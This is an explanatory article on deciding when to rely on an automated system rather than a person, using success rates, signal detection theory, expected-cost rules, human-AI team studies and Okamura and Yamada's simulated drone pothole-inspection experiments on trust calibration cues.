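# Comparing human and automated performance as conditions change, to decide when to trust an automated system

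## The comparison behind the decision to trust a system

An automated system is a machine or program that does a task a person would otherwise do, such as steering a car, screening baggage or reading a medical scan. People who work with one have to decide, often many times a day, whether to leave the task to the system or do it themselves. They sometimes rely on the system when they shouldn't, and sometimes reject it when they should use it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on that decision, describes pilots who left an autopilot in charge while it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. To prevent both mistakes, a designer needs a standard for when people should rely on the system. One workable standard is that the system should do the task when it would do it better than the person.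 Which is better can change with the conditions, because bad weather or poor maintenance makes a machine perform worse, and darkness or fatigue does the same to a person.

When a drone photographs a road for inspection, either its software or its operator must judge whether each image shows a pothole. If the software judges 80% of the images correctly, whether to use it still depends on how well the operator would do. An operator who would get 95% right should judge the images, but one who would get only 65% right, because the images are dark or the shift is in its ninth hour, should leave them to the software. A rule such as "use the system only when it is at least 90% reliable" therefore depends on a guess about how well the person would do, usually an unstated one. To state the guess, the designer needs a human baseline, which is an estimate of how often the person would succeed or fail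 at the same task.

### Two success rates and two beliefs

The notation comes from *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), which used simulated drone inspections of this kind. P_auto is the probability that the system does a task correctly under current conditions, and P_man is the probability that the person does it correctly by hand. Both describe actual performance, whether or not anybody knows their values. The user has an estimate of each, and these estimates can be badly wrong.

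| | The system | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | P_auto | P_man |
| User's own estimate of it | Trust | Self-confidence |

Reliance is the observable act of letting the system do the task. If the user cares only about getting the task right, reliance reveals that trust exceeds self-confidence. It reveals nothing about whether the choice was a good one, which depends on the upper row of the table. Okamura and Yamada accordingly define each mistake by a pair of inequalities:

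- Over-trust: trust > self-confidence, although P_man > P_auto.
- Under-trust: trust < self-confidence, although P_man < P_auto.

Lee and See use an older, simpler definition, in which overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, regardless of the person's own ability. The two definitions can conflict. A user who thinks the system achieves 97% when it achieves 90% overrates it, but is right to rely on it if they would achieve only 75% by hand. Another user thinks the system achieves 75% and expects to achieve 70% by hand, but the true figures are 80% and 85%. This user underrates the system but is still wrong to rely on it, because they underrate themselves even more. A display that corrected only their estimate of the system would strengthen their mistaken reliance on it.

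An example in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) has the same gap. A sniper wrongly doubts that a rifle's automatic targeting works at 1,000 yards and takes the shot unaided. Lucas and colleagues call this undertrust and expect it to cause more misses. It would do so only if the sniper's own hit rate at that distance is lower than the rifle's.

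It seems safer to keep self-confidence separate from P_man than to assume that people know their own abilities. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation whose performance was modelled on their own and was exactly as good. However, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020), a doctoral thesis that develops the same framework, compares trust directly with P_man and cites earlier research in which users judged their manual performance appropriately.

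Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, represent all four quantities separately in a mathematical model that shows why the beliefs can stay wrong. While evidence about a capability is available, the operator's belief moves partway towards the true value at each step. Without evidence, the belief drifts back towards its starting point. An air traffic controller can watch how the radar is performing without acting on it, but a photocopier's automatic sorter can be observed only while it is being used. An operator who switches from a system like the sorter to manual control stops learning about the system, and may keep avoiding it long after it has become the better performer.

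Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Whether trust leads to reliance depends on workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the system on, and whether there is time to do so. Researchers often infer trust from reliance, but this is a simplification. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, yet studies measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. Such a count cannot show whether users were right to follow them.

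It can also be unclear whether to judge reliance on a system before or after the outcome is known. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who receive advice from an AI and finds three competing ways of scoring reliance, all of which grade each decision after the fact. Suppose the person's first answer is wrong, the advice is wrong too, and the final answer stays wrong. This counts as over-reliance under the "traditional" view and as detrimental reliance under the "dominance" view, which is based on technology's influence on the user. The "appropriateness" view excludes the case because the advice changed nothing. None of these quite meets a designer's needs, because a good choice can still lead to a wrong answer. A person who would get 82% right and hands the task to a system that gets 90% right has chosen well, yet one decision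 in ten will count as over-reliance under the traditional view. No user could have avoided those failures unless something visible set them apart beforehand. The pairs of inequalities apply to success rates under stated conditions, so they can be used to judge the choice by what someone could have known in advance.

### What a success rate leaves out

A pothole inspector can miss a pothole that is there or raise a false alarm by reporting one that is not. The number of each error depends partly on the base rate, the share of images that contain a pothole. The invented counts below are for 1,000 images with a base rate of 30%, so 300 show a pothole and 700 do not.

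| | Potholes found | Misses | False alarms | Clean roads passed | Share correct | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 240 | 60 | 70 | 630 | 87% | 2.12 |
| Person | 270 | 30 | 100 | 600 | 87% | 2.35 |

P_auto and P_man are equal here, but the person finds 30 more potholes than the automated system and also sends the repair crew to 30 more stretches of sound road. Which pattern is preferable depends on the consequences of each kind of error. The share of correct answers can also overstate an inspector's skill. An inspector who never looked at an image and always answered "no pothole" would be right 70% of the time.

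The last column guards against that. It comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer tells a signal from noise. Each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a pothole. The amount varies, since a shadow on clean asphalt can look like a hole, so the evidence from clean roads forms one bell curve and the evidence from damaged roads forms another, further along and overlapping the first. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes some threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a 2025 paper on what people fail to notice, gives the standard calculation:

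d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The system finds 240 of 300 potholes, a hit rate of 0.80, and raises 70 false alarms on 700 clean roads, a rate of 0.10, so its d' is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. The inspector who always answers no has equal hit and false-alarm rates, which means no sensitivity at all. (The formula fails at rates of exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a 2021 paper on imagery and perception, deals with this by adding half a count to the cell concerned.)

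The criterion is separate from sensitivity (d'). An observer can move the criterion when the payoffs change, and a designer can adjust it in software. Either change trades misses against false alarms and leaves d' the same. Fog lowers d' by making the signal and noise distributions overlap more, and changing the criterion can't undo that.

A change in the base rate can also reverse a comparison, even if the person and the system keep the hit and false-alarm rates in the table. When 50% of the images show potholes, the person gets 88% right and the system 85%. When only 10% do, the system leads, 89% to 86%. A baseline measured on a test set half full of potholes may therefore lead to the wrong choice for a road that has few.

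### Where the better performer changes

Suppose fog thickens in steps from level 0 (clear air) to level 6, and every error counts the same. The automated system's performance starts higher than the human's but falls faster. As an invented example, let P_auto = 0.96 − 0.06f and P_man = 0.84 − 0.02f, where f is the fog level.

| Fog level | P_auto | P_man | Better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.84 | System |
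| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | System |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.76 | Person |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Person |

Setting the two expressions equal gives 0.12 = 0.04f, so the crossover point is level 3. This point depends on both the operator and the system. If the operator were tired and had a success rate 12 percentage points lower at every level, the crossover would move to level 6, and the software should keep control at level 3 instead of handing over.

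Averages hide these differences. If four days in five are clear and the fifth has fog at level 5, the system gets 90% right overall and the person 82%. Using the system on the clear days and the person on the foggy day gets 91.6% right, which is better than using the system every day. But a user who lowers their estimate of the system's accuracy only from 96% to 90% as the fog comes in will keep relying on it at level 5, where it gets 66% right and they would get 74%. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust.

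If the designer overestimates the person's performance by four points, the computed crossover drops from level 3 to level 2, and the person takes over too early. If the two lines were closer to parallel, losing, say, five and four points per level, the same error would move the crossover by four levels. But the designer picks the wrong performer only where the true gap is smaller than the error, so a four-point error can never lower performance by more than four points at any level of fog. A rough human baseline is therefore good enough where one performer is far ahead, but it becomes risky when there are so many tasks, or failures are so serious, that a few points matter.

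Real curves may not look like these. Okamura and Yamada assumed, based on laboratory work with degraded images, that bad weather would hurt the software's performance more than the person's. Fog might impair a system that uses radar less than it impairs the human eye, and two curves can cross twice or not at all.

### When the comparison makes sense, and who makes it

In the thesis, Okamura sets three conditions on the framework. The person and the system must be interchangeable, the choice between them must recur, and the user's goal must be performance. Okamura says these conditions are met by security inspection, diagnosis in which a doctor can accept the machine's reading or make one unaided, and self-driving cars that let the driver take over. A car with no role for a driver does not meet them, and neither does an AI that replaces the doctor outright, because the passenger can only stop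 the car and the patient can only reject the diagnosis, not do the job themselves.

That exclusion is right for the passenger but too strict for everyone else. A regulator deciding whether driverless cars may carry passengers on a city's streets is choosing between human and automated driving for the same thousands of trips. The comparison still applies, with P_man now describing the drivers the cars would replace.

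Interchangeability also limits what counts as a fair baseline. P_man has to describe the performance of the person who would take over, with the same images and the same time allowed. How well a rested expert performs with an hour available does not show how well an operator will perform in fifteen seconds.

The second condition is needed because a success rate is calculated over many similar cases, and a decision that nobody will face again has no such cases to count. Okamura likens the recurring choice to a two-armed bandit, a textbook problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing how often each pays out. People use automation not only for its performance but also to save time or to free themselves for something else. A driver who wants to answer messages may turn on the autopilot knowing that it drives slightly worse, and it would be inaccurate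 to call that over-trust.

Different people can make the estimate at different times. Before release, a designer can calculate P_auto from the sensors and algorithms. Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating P_man from the task and the environment or, if there is no model, from trial runs with users. A regulator can use these figures to limit where and in what weather a system may operate. Designers and regulators both rely on averages over people and days they have not seen. The operator can see the current fog and feel their own tiredness, but can judge only by their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves.

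Okamura's design adds a second program that estimates the success rates of both the user and the automated system during the work, and alerts the user when their choices don't match those estimates. The user still makes the decision and is responsible for the outcome. For the alert to be right, the program must correctly estimate whether this user is currently more likely to succeed than the system, and a baseline averaged over other people may not be accurate enough for that.

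## The decision rule when errors and costs differ

The share of correct answers counts all mistakes equally, but in inspection work they are rarely equally bad. A missed pothole can wreck a wheel, while a false alarm only wastes a repair crew's trip. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists some traditional strategies for dividing work between people and machines: give each function to whichever is more capable, automate everything a machine can do, or find the most economical arrangement. When the consequences of errors are taken into account, the more capable performer is not always the more economical one.

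### Expected cost

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between a person and automation to detect failures. Like signal detection theory, it uses expected value, the average result over many cases. The designer needs the probabilities that the person and the automation will each miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The designer also needs the prior probability of a failure (the base rate) and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, all of which are the same whoever does the task.

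Let p be the base rate, m a performer's miss rate and f their false-alarm rate. The average cost per case is then:

expected cost = p × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

The task should go to whichever has the lower expected cost, the human or the automated system. Expected cost already accounts for the benefits of correct decisions if the cost of a miss is the full difference between finding a pothole and missing it, and the cost of a false alarm is the full difference between passing a clean road and reporting a pothole on it.

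Suppose 10% of a drone's images show a pothole, and the unit of cost is one wasted crew trip, so a false alarm costs 1. The invented figures below compare an operator with software working in fog.

| | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Share correct | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Expected cost if a miss costs 10 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected cost if a miss costs 50 | 1.09 | 0.86 |

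At a miss cost of 10, the person's expected cost is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 for misses plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 for false alarms, or 0.29. The person is more accurate and has the lower expected cost. At a miss cost of 50, the system has the lower expected cost, although it gets 63% of the images right, compared with the person's 89%.

In 1,000 images, the system finds ten more potholes than the person but sends the crew on 270 more wasted trips, so it is cheaper only if a missed pothole costs more than 27 wasted trips. The designer only has to judge whether a miss costs more than that, which is often easier than putting an exact figure on it. The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate. It falls to 12 trips if 20% of the images show potholes, and rises to 147 if only 2% do.

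Both the person and the system also have to cost less than sending a crew to every stretch of road without looking at any images. That policy never misses a pothole and costs 0.90 per image in wasted trips. At a miss cost of 50, the person's careful inspection costs more than this, and the system's costs only slightly less. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models how people and automated checkers catch errors, fixes the false-alarm rate because, without a limit or a cost on false alarms, rejecting everything would catch every error.

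An inspector who does worse than no inspection probably has the wrong criterion. The person in the example has a higher sensitivity (d') than the system, 2.12 against 1.53, but says yes too rarely for a task in which misses are so costly. If the bell curves of signal detection theory describe the evidence, a person who accepted false alarms on 40% of clean roads, as the system does, would miss only about 3% of potholes, and the expected cost would drop from 1.09 to 0.51, compared with 0.72 for the system at its best setting. When misses become more costly, a designer should therefore try moving the person's criterion before handing the task to the system. An operator who has spent years avoiding false alarms may not change on request, in which case the error rates in the table are the right ones to use.

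With some cost structures, the person's opinion can't change which action is best. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and can either start cleaning it at once or check it first. Checking a container that is empty wastes 750 Israeli shekels, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. If the operator also thinks the container is empty, the chance that it still holds milk is 0.00003, so cleaning at once has an expected cost of less than one shekel, compared with almost 750 for checking. Checking would be better only if the chance of finding milk were above about 13%. The alert is so much more reliable than the operator that the chance stays below that even when the operator suspects a false alert, so cleaning is still the better choice.

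### Benefits beyond the task itself

Okamura proposes extending the trust framework for users who care about more than performance by comparing expected utilities instead of success rates. An option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected utility is P_auto for using the system and P_man for working by hand, so the original comparison is a special case.

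Okamura's examples come from driving. Somebody who enjoys driving attaches more utility to the outcomes of driving by hand, and so may reasonably drive by hand even where the system drives better. In a zone where traffic rules forbid automated driving, every automated outcome has a utility of zero, and the driver must take over. A driver who wants to write a message has the extra option of writing it while the system drives. This option has four outcomes, because the drive and the message can each succeed or fail.

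A second task can move the crossover point a long way. In the earlier fog example, the crossover was at level 3. Suppose the operator can do paperwork while the software inspects, finished paperwork is worth a tenth of a correct inspection, and the operator has a 90% chance of finishing it. This adds 0.09 to the expected utility of using the software at every fog level. Since the software loses 0.04 per level relative to the operator, the crossover moves up by 2.25 levels, to 5.25. The benefit of a lighter workload can be added in the same way.

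Adding the two benefits together works for paperwork but not for driving, because a finished message is worth nothing to a driver who has crashed. In driving, each of the four outcomes needs its own utility. These utilities also depend on whose interests are counted. The driver gains from the message and a pedestrian doesn't, so a regulator would leave out the message's benefit and might reach a different decision from the same success rates. A program meant to detect over-trust needs the utilities in advance, because almost any choice looks rational if they are picked afterwards. Okamura presents the extension as a concept that still needs empirical evaluation.

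### When the estimates are uncertain

We have treated the error rates as exact so far, but a designer has to estimate them. If the person's miss rate of 0.20 came from a trial in which they missed ten of 50 potholes, its standard error is about 0.057. At a miss cost of 50, that adds a standard error of 0.28 to the person's cost per image, which is larger than the gap of 0.23 between the person and the system.

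Expected cost rises in proportion to the error rates, so for a choice that someone has to make today, only the average of the plausible error rates matters. A safety margin, such as a rule that the system may take over only if its expected cost is lower than the person's by at least 0.3, would leave the task with the person, at an expected loss of 0.23 per image.

A margin makes sense when the estimate is likely to be wrong in one direction. A developer who tested the software in light fog, or who picked the best of several versions on a single test, has probably overestimated its performance, and the margin should match the likely overestimate. A margin can also cover the cost of the handover, which matters when the fog repeatedly thickens and thins past the crossover point. It can also be justified if losses grow faster than the number of errors. A hundred missed potholes spread over a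 year may be tolerable, but a hundred in one night could close a road network. Designers who fear such losses may prefer to compare the worst plausible costs, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value.

The alternative to a margin is to measure again. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss it allows, compared with the best choice available without it. This value can't be negative, because a decision-maker can ignore the information. The paper applies the definition to advice from an AI, but it works just as well for a trial of the operator.

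Suppose the person's true miss rate is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30. With a miss cost of 50, the person would cost 0.59 or 1.59 per image, an average of 1.09, so without a trial the designer picks the system at 0.86. If a trial revealed the true rate, the designer would pick the person half the time, at 0.59, and the average cost would fall to about 0.73. The trial is therefore worth about 0.135 per image. Over 10,000 images this is 1,350 wasted trips, enough to justify a fairly large trial, but over 500 images it is only 68. A real trial is worth less because it leaves some doubt about the rate. If the plausible rates were 0.18 and 0.22, the trial would be worth nothing, since the person would cost more than the system at either rate.

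### Letting the person and the system work together

There is a third option, in which the system inspects the image and the person decides after seeing its answer. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives an upper limit on how well such a team can tell signal from noise:

d' of the team ≤ √(d' of the person² + d' of the system²)

For the pothole example, the limit is √(2.12² + 1.53²), or 2.62. To approach it, the person must adjust their criterion to the system's answer. A report from the system raises the chance of a pothole from 10% to 20%, and a "clean" answer lowers it to 1.8%. If a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms, the person should overrule a report only when the image looks at least 12.5 times more typical of clean road than of a pothole. After a "clean" answer, they should report a pothole if the image looks even slightly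 more typical of one than of clean road.

A person who did this perfectly would bring the expected cost down to about 0.40 per image, compared with 0.51 for the person alone and 0.72 for the system alone, each at its best setting. If the system reported how strong its evidence was instead of just yes or no, the cost could fall to about 0.35. However, the team takes up the operator's time on every image. With yes-or-no reports, the team saves 0.32 per image compared with running the system alone, so it is worth having only if the operator's time on each image costs less than about a third of a wasted trip.

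All of these figures depend on the assumption that the person and the system make their errors independently. Amin and colleagues show how much this matters with a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both raise a flag, it is 83.1%. A hospital that treats patients only when the chance of disease is above 50% would therefore treat after two flags but not after one. But if the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and makes exactly the same mistakes, its flag adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5% when both raise a flag. A doctor who takes the AI's flag as independent confirmation will wrongly believe the chance is 83.1%.

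Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when it makes a team perform worse than one of its members. In their model, evidence comes in pieces called cues. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than either member alone, but one who ignores the overlap counts the shared cues twice.

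The paper's formulas give thresholds for the AI's strength relative to the person's. The table converts these thresholds into accuracies, assuming the person is right 80% of the time alone, gives the AI's evidence full weight and completely ignores the overlap.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | AI accuracy below 97.9% | 97.9% to 99.6% |
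| 50% | Never | AI accuracy below 85.8% | 85.8% to 88.3% |
| 90% | AI accuracy below 77.4% | 77.4% to 80.8% | 80.8% to 81.3% |

The last column stops where the AI has all of the person's cues as well as its own. There, the person adds no information and can only worsen the AI's answer by overweighting the shared cues. Even a fairly weak AI is worth consulting when the overlap in cues is small, but when the overlap is large, the team is the best choice only if the AI is about as accurate as the person.

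Weak advice does little damage in this model. By the same formulas, double-counting lowers the person's accuracy from 80% to about 78.6% at worst, as long as they give the AI's evidence no more than full weight. Giving it less weight reduces the damage further but makes less use of good advice. At half weight, an AI with 90% overlap starts to help when its accuracy reaches 74%, instead of 77%. But with 50% overlap, the AI alone becomes more accurate than the team at 84%, instead of 86%.

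Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers. Overall, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with help. Workers helped by GPT-4o scored 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Workers helped by Llama scored 79.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 78.7% Llama scored alone.

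The main problem here was that workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Double-counting was a smaller problem, since the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Workers who disagreed with GPT-4o adopted its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. It sided with GPT-4o 92% of the time and raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute this to workers' ability to read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule lacked. Both AIs are well behind those of late 2026, and in the model a stronger AI should work alone on more tasks.

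These calculations use the AI's actual accuracy, which a person consulting it on a new kind of task may not know. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who makes numerical forecasts with access to an AI's. The person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts resemble them, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. Byun and Wilder look for a rule that beats the person's own forecast at every level of AI quality the person considers plausible. Their rule removes the part of the AI's forecast that the person's forecast predicts, then adjusts the person's forecast slightly in the direction of what is left. This is guaranteed to help if the AI's forecasts carry a minimum amount of information about the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If they do,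 the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, or the person bad enough, to make up for it. No such condition applies when the AI's quality is known, because then any new information can help.

Human and AI errors are often correlated. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions about real events, Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On predictions of the results of social-science experiments, it was 0.22. Prompting the AI to argue against the obvious answer reduced these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34 respectively, the latter being the only negative correlation that any of their prompts produced. Even then, the gain in accuracy was small. The average squared error on the social-science predictions fell from 0.00524, the best achievable from the human forecasts alone, to 0.00490, and on ForecastBench it hardly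 changed.

### What experiments on teams have found

Under the theory, a team can do better than both its members or worse than one of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, so that results on different scales could be averaged. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever member was better alone (g = −0.23). A small part of that deficit may be a statistical artifact, because picking the higher of two measured scores tends to pick one that chance has raised.

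The deficit depended strongly on which member was better:

| | Team compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

One experiment in the collection used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In sorting images of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed. A simpler explanation for the hotel reviews is that people had almost nothing to add. If half the reviews were fake and the person's evidence was independent of the AI's, the square-root limit implies that a perfect combination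 of a 55% person and a 73% AI would have got only about 73.4% right.

The results vary so much between experiments that the average doesn't reliably predict the result for any single task. Choices between fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while tasks such as writing or drawing showed a gain (g = 0.19) too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

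Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The pattern is similar, with teams beating people alone (g = 0.53) but falling short of their better member (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could contribute to the second figure, because the other experiments never measured the AI alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that an assistant helps its user, but not whether the user should be involved at all.

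In the update, teams compared more favorably with their better member when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is an association, and the 2024 review had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to establish a gain. Using the software on clear days and the operator on foggy ones divides up the images rather than the steps of inspecting each one. The operator also doesn't have to weigh the software's answer against their own, as the ChatBench workers did when they lost accuracy with GPT-4o.

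## Simulated drone inspections in changing weather

Using the software in clear weather and the operator in fog works only if the operator switches at the right time. In an online experiment with a simulated drone, Okamura and Yamada tested whether a warning could prompt people to switch. They ran two follow-up experiments the same year, and all three experiments depend on a human baseline.

### The rule behind the warning

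In the first experiment, participants flew the drone along a route with 30 checkpoints, ten of which had potholes, drawn as dark brown patches on images of the road. At each checkpoint they chose "Auto" or "Manual". Auto showed the software's answer and the image for three seconds, while Manual showed the image and left the answer to the participant. Participants weren't told which answers were right, because that information wouldn't be available in a real inspection. They read in the instructions that people inspecting by hand succeed 75% of the time on average, and that the software was very reliable but its performance could fluctuate with the weather. An indicator at the bottom of the screen always showed the software's current reliability.

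Okamura and Yamada set P_auto at 90% for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm darkened the view, and P_auto dropped to 50%. The software's sensitivity (d') fell from 1.8 to 0.1, so it could barely tell a damaged road from a clean one. Always answering "no pothole" would have been right at two-thirds of the checkpoints, more often than the software was.

Of the two inequalities that define over-trust, the program reads the first (trust > self-confidence) from the participant's choice, and the designer supplies the second (P_man > P_auto). The rule then works as follows:

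1. If the participant chooses Auto at a checkpoint where P_man > P_auto, the program marks that checkpoint.
2. If the current checkpoint has a mark and at least one of the previous two does as well, the program concludes that the participant is over-trusting the software.
3. It shows a warning, called a trust calibration cue, right after the participant presses the button.

A single use of Auto therefore doesn't trigger a cue. The program never estimated anyone's ability. Okamura and Yamada assumed that bad weather would hurt the software more, so the second inequality was false in good weather and true in the storm.

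Inferring trust from people's choices also assumes that their use of a system reflects their trust in it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, a 2019 experiment, found that people relied to some extent on a poor decision aid even though they trusted it less than themselves. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people a colour-identification aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People's use of the aid followed its reliability, but their trust didn't differ between the two groups, so a program that inferred trust from use would have wrongly reported a difference in trust.

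People in the drone experiment also had a reason to choose Auto that was unrelated to trust. Their goal was to inspect 22 checkpoints in 510 seconds. Okamura and Yamada expected each flight between checkpoints to take ten seconds, an automatic inspection ten, and a manual one 15, so someone who used Auto at the six good-weather checkpoints and Manual at the other 16 would have needed 520 seconds. Okamura and Yamada doubt that the time difference mattered much, because people who saw cues switched to manual inspection anyway. But the time difference may explain some of the behaviour of people who saw no cues.

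### What the cues changed

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people and analysed the 116 who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. The other 78 accidentally flew the drone far from the route and ran out of time. One group received no cues, and the other four each received a different one: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon face on the drone, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." They compared checkpoints 1 to 6, in good weather, with checkpoints 10 to 15, by which time the cues could have had an effect.

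| Cue | People | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | d' in storm | Share correct in storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Cartoon face | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |

All four groups with cues inspected by hand significantly more often in the storm than before it. But during the storm, only the group with the written message inspected by hand significantly more often than the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it mentioned the choice, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong. Just under half of the message group received a warning at the ninth checkpoint, and only 7% did at the fifteenth.

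The written message also raised d' significantly compared with no cue. The share of correct answers was 12 points higher with the message, but it didn't differ significantly among the groups. I would expect the change in who did the inspecting to produce a gain of about that size.

In the storm, people who inspected by hand were right 86% of the time, and the software was right 50% of the time. At those rates, choosing Manual 22% of the time should give 58% correct, and choosing it 63% of the time should give 73%, both close to the measured figures. Inspecting everything by hand would have given 86%, so the message achieved a little under half of the possible improvement.

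The result for d' needs some caution because six checkpoints contain only about two potholes on average. A participant's hit rate can therefore take only a few values, including 0 and 1, where the formula for d' fails without a correction.

Okamura and Yamada also conclude that the reliability indicator failed, because the group without cues kept using the software after the indicator showed its decline. They suggest that these participants noticed the change but had too little time to work out how it would affect the results. The evidence for failure is weaker than it seems. Manual choices in this group rose by seven points, and with only 28 people the data are compatible with anything from a fall of six points to a rise of 20. Every group saw the indicator, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without it. It does show that most people who saw the indicator still relied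 on software that was right half the time.

### The human baseline in the first experiment

Participants who chose Manual were right 81% of the time at the first three checkpoints and 80% at the next three. In the storm, their success rate was 85%, then 86%, then 90%. The rise wasn't statistically significant. Okamura and Yamada took the figures as support for their assumption that bad weather wouldn't hurt manual inspection much.

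The figures are weak evidence of how people perform in storms in general, because Okamura and Yamada designed the images so that people would get more than 75% right on average. This made P_man almost as much a design choice as P_auto. In a real storm, water might cover the pothole or blur the lens so badly that nobody could see it. If the storm had cut manual success to 40%, the same written message would have lowered the share of correct answers by about four points, because it moved 41% of the choices from Auto to Manual.

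The study also measured manual performance only at checkpoints where people chose Manual. They chose it about 116 times in 696 inspections in good weather, or once per person on average, and much more often in the storm. The two success rates therefore come from different mixes of people. Suppose half the participants get 95% right by hand and the other half 75%, whatever the weather. If both halves choose Manual equally often in good weather, the measured rate is 85%. If the better half chooses it three times as often as the other half in the storm, the measured rate rises to 90%, although nobody has improved. Practice could also raise the rate in the storm, since the storm always came second.

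The exclusion of 78 people, 40% of those recruited, creates a further problem. All of them had struggled with the controls, and such people may also be worse at inspecting images under time pressure. The remaining groups were also uneven. Equal assignment would have put about 39 people in each, but 29 remained in the written-message group and only 18 in the red-triangle group. If the exclusions removed different kinds of people from different groups, the groups differ in more than their cues.

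None of these biases is likely to explain the whole 36-point gap between people and software in the storm. But biases of this kind could plausibly explain the software's lead in good weather, which was only nine points.

### Alternating weather and a separate baseline

The second experiment in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) dealt with several of these problems. First, 32 other people inspected the images entirely by hand, half of them in good weather and half in the storm. They had no software, so they couldn't choose which images to inspect themselves, and each person saw only one kind of weather, so the order of the conditions couldn't affect the results. They got 83% right in good weather and 79% in the storm, whereas the first experiment had suggested that manual performance was better in the storm.

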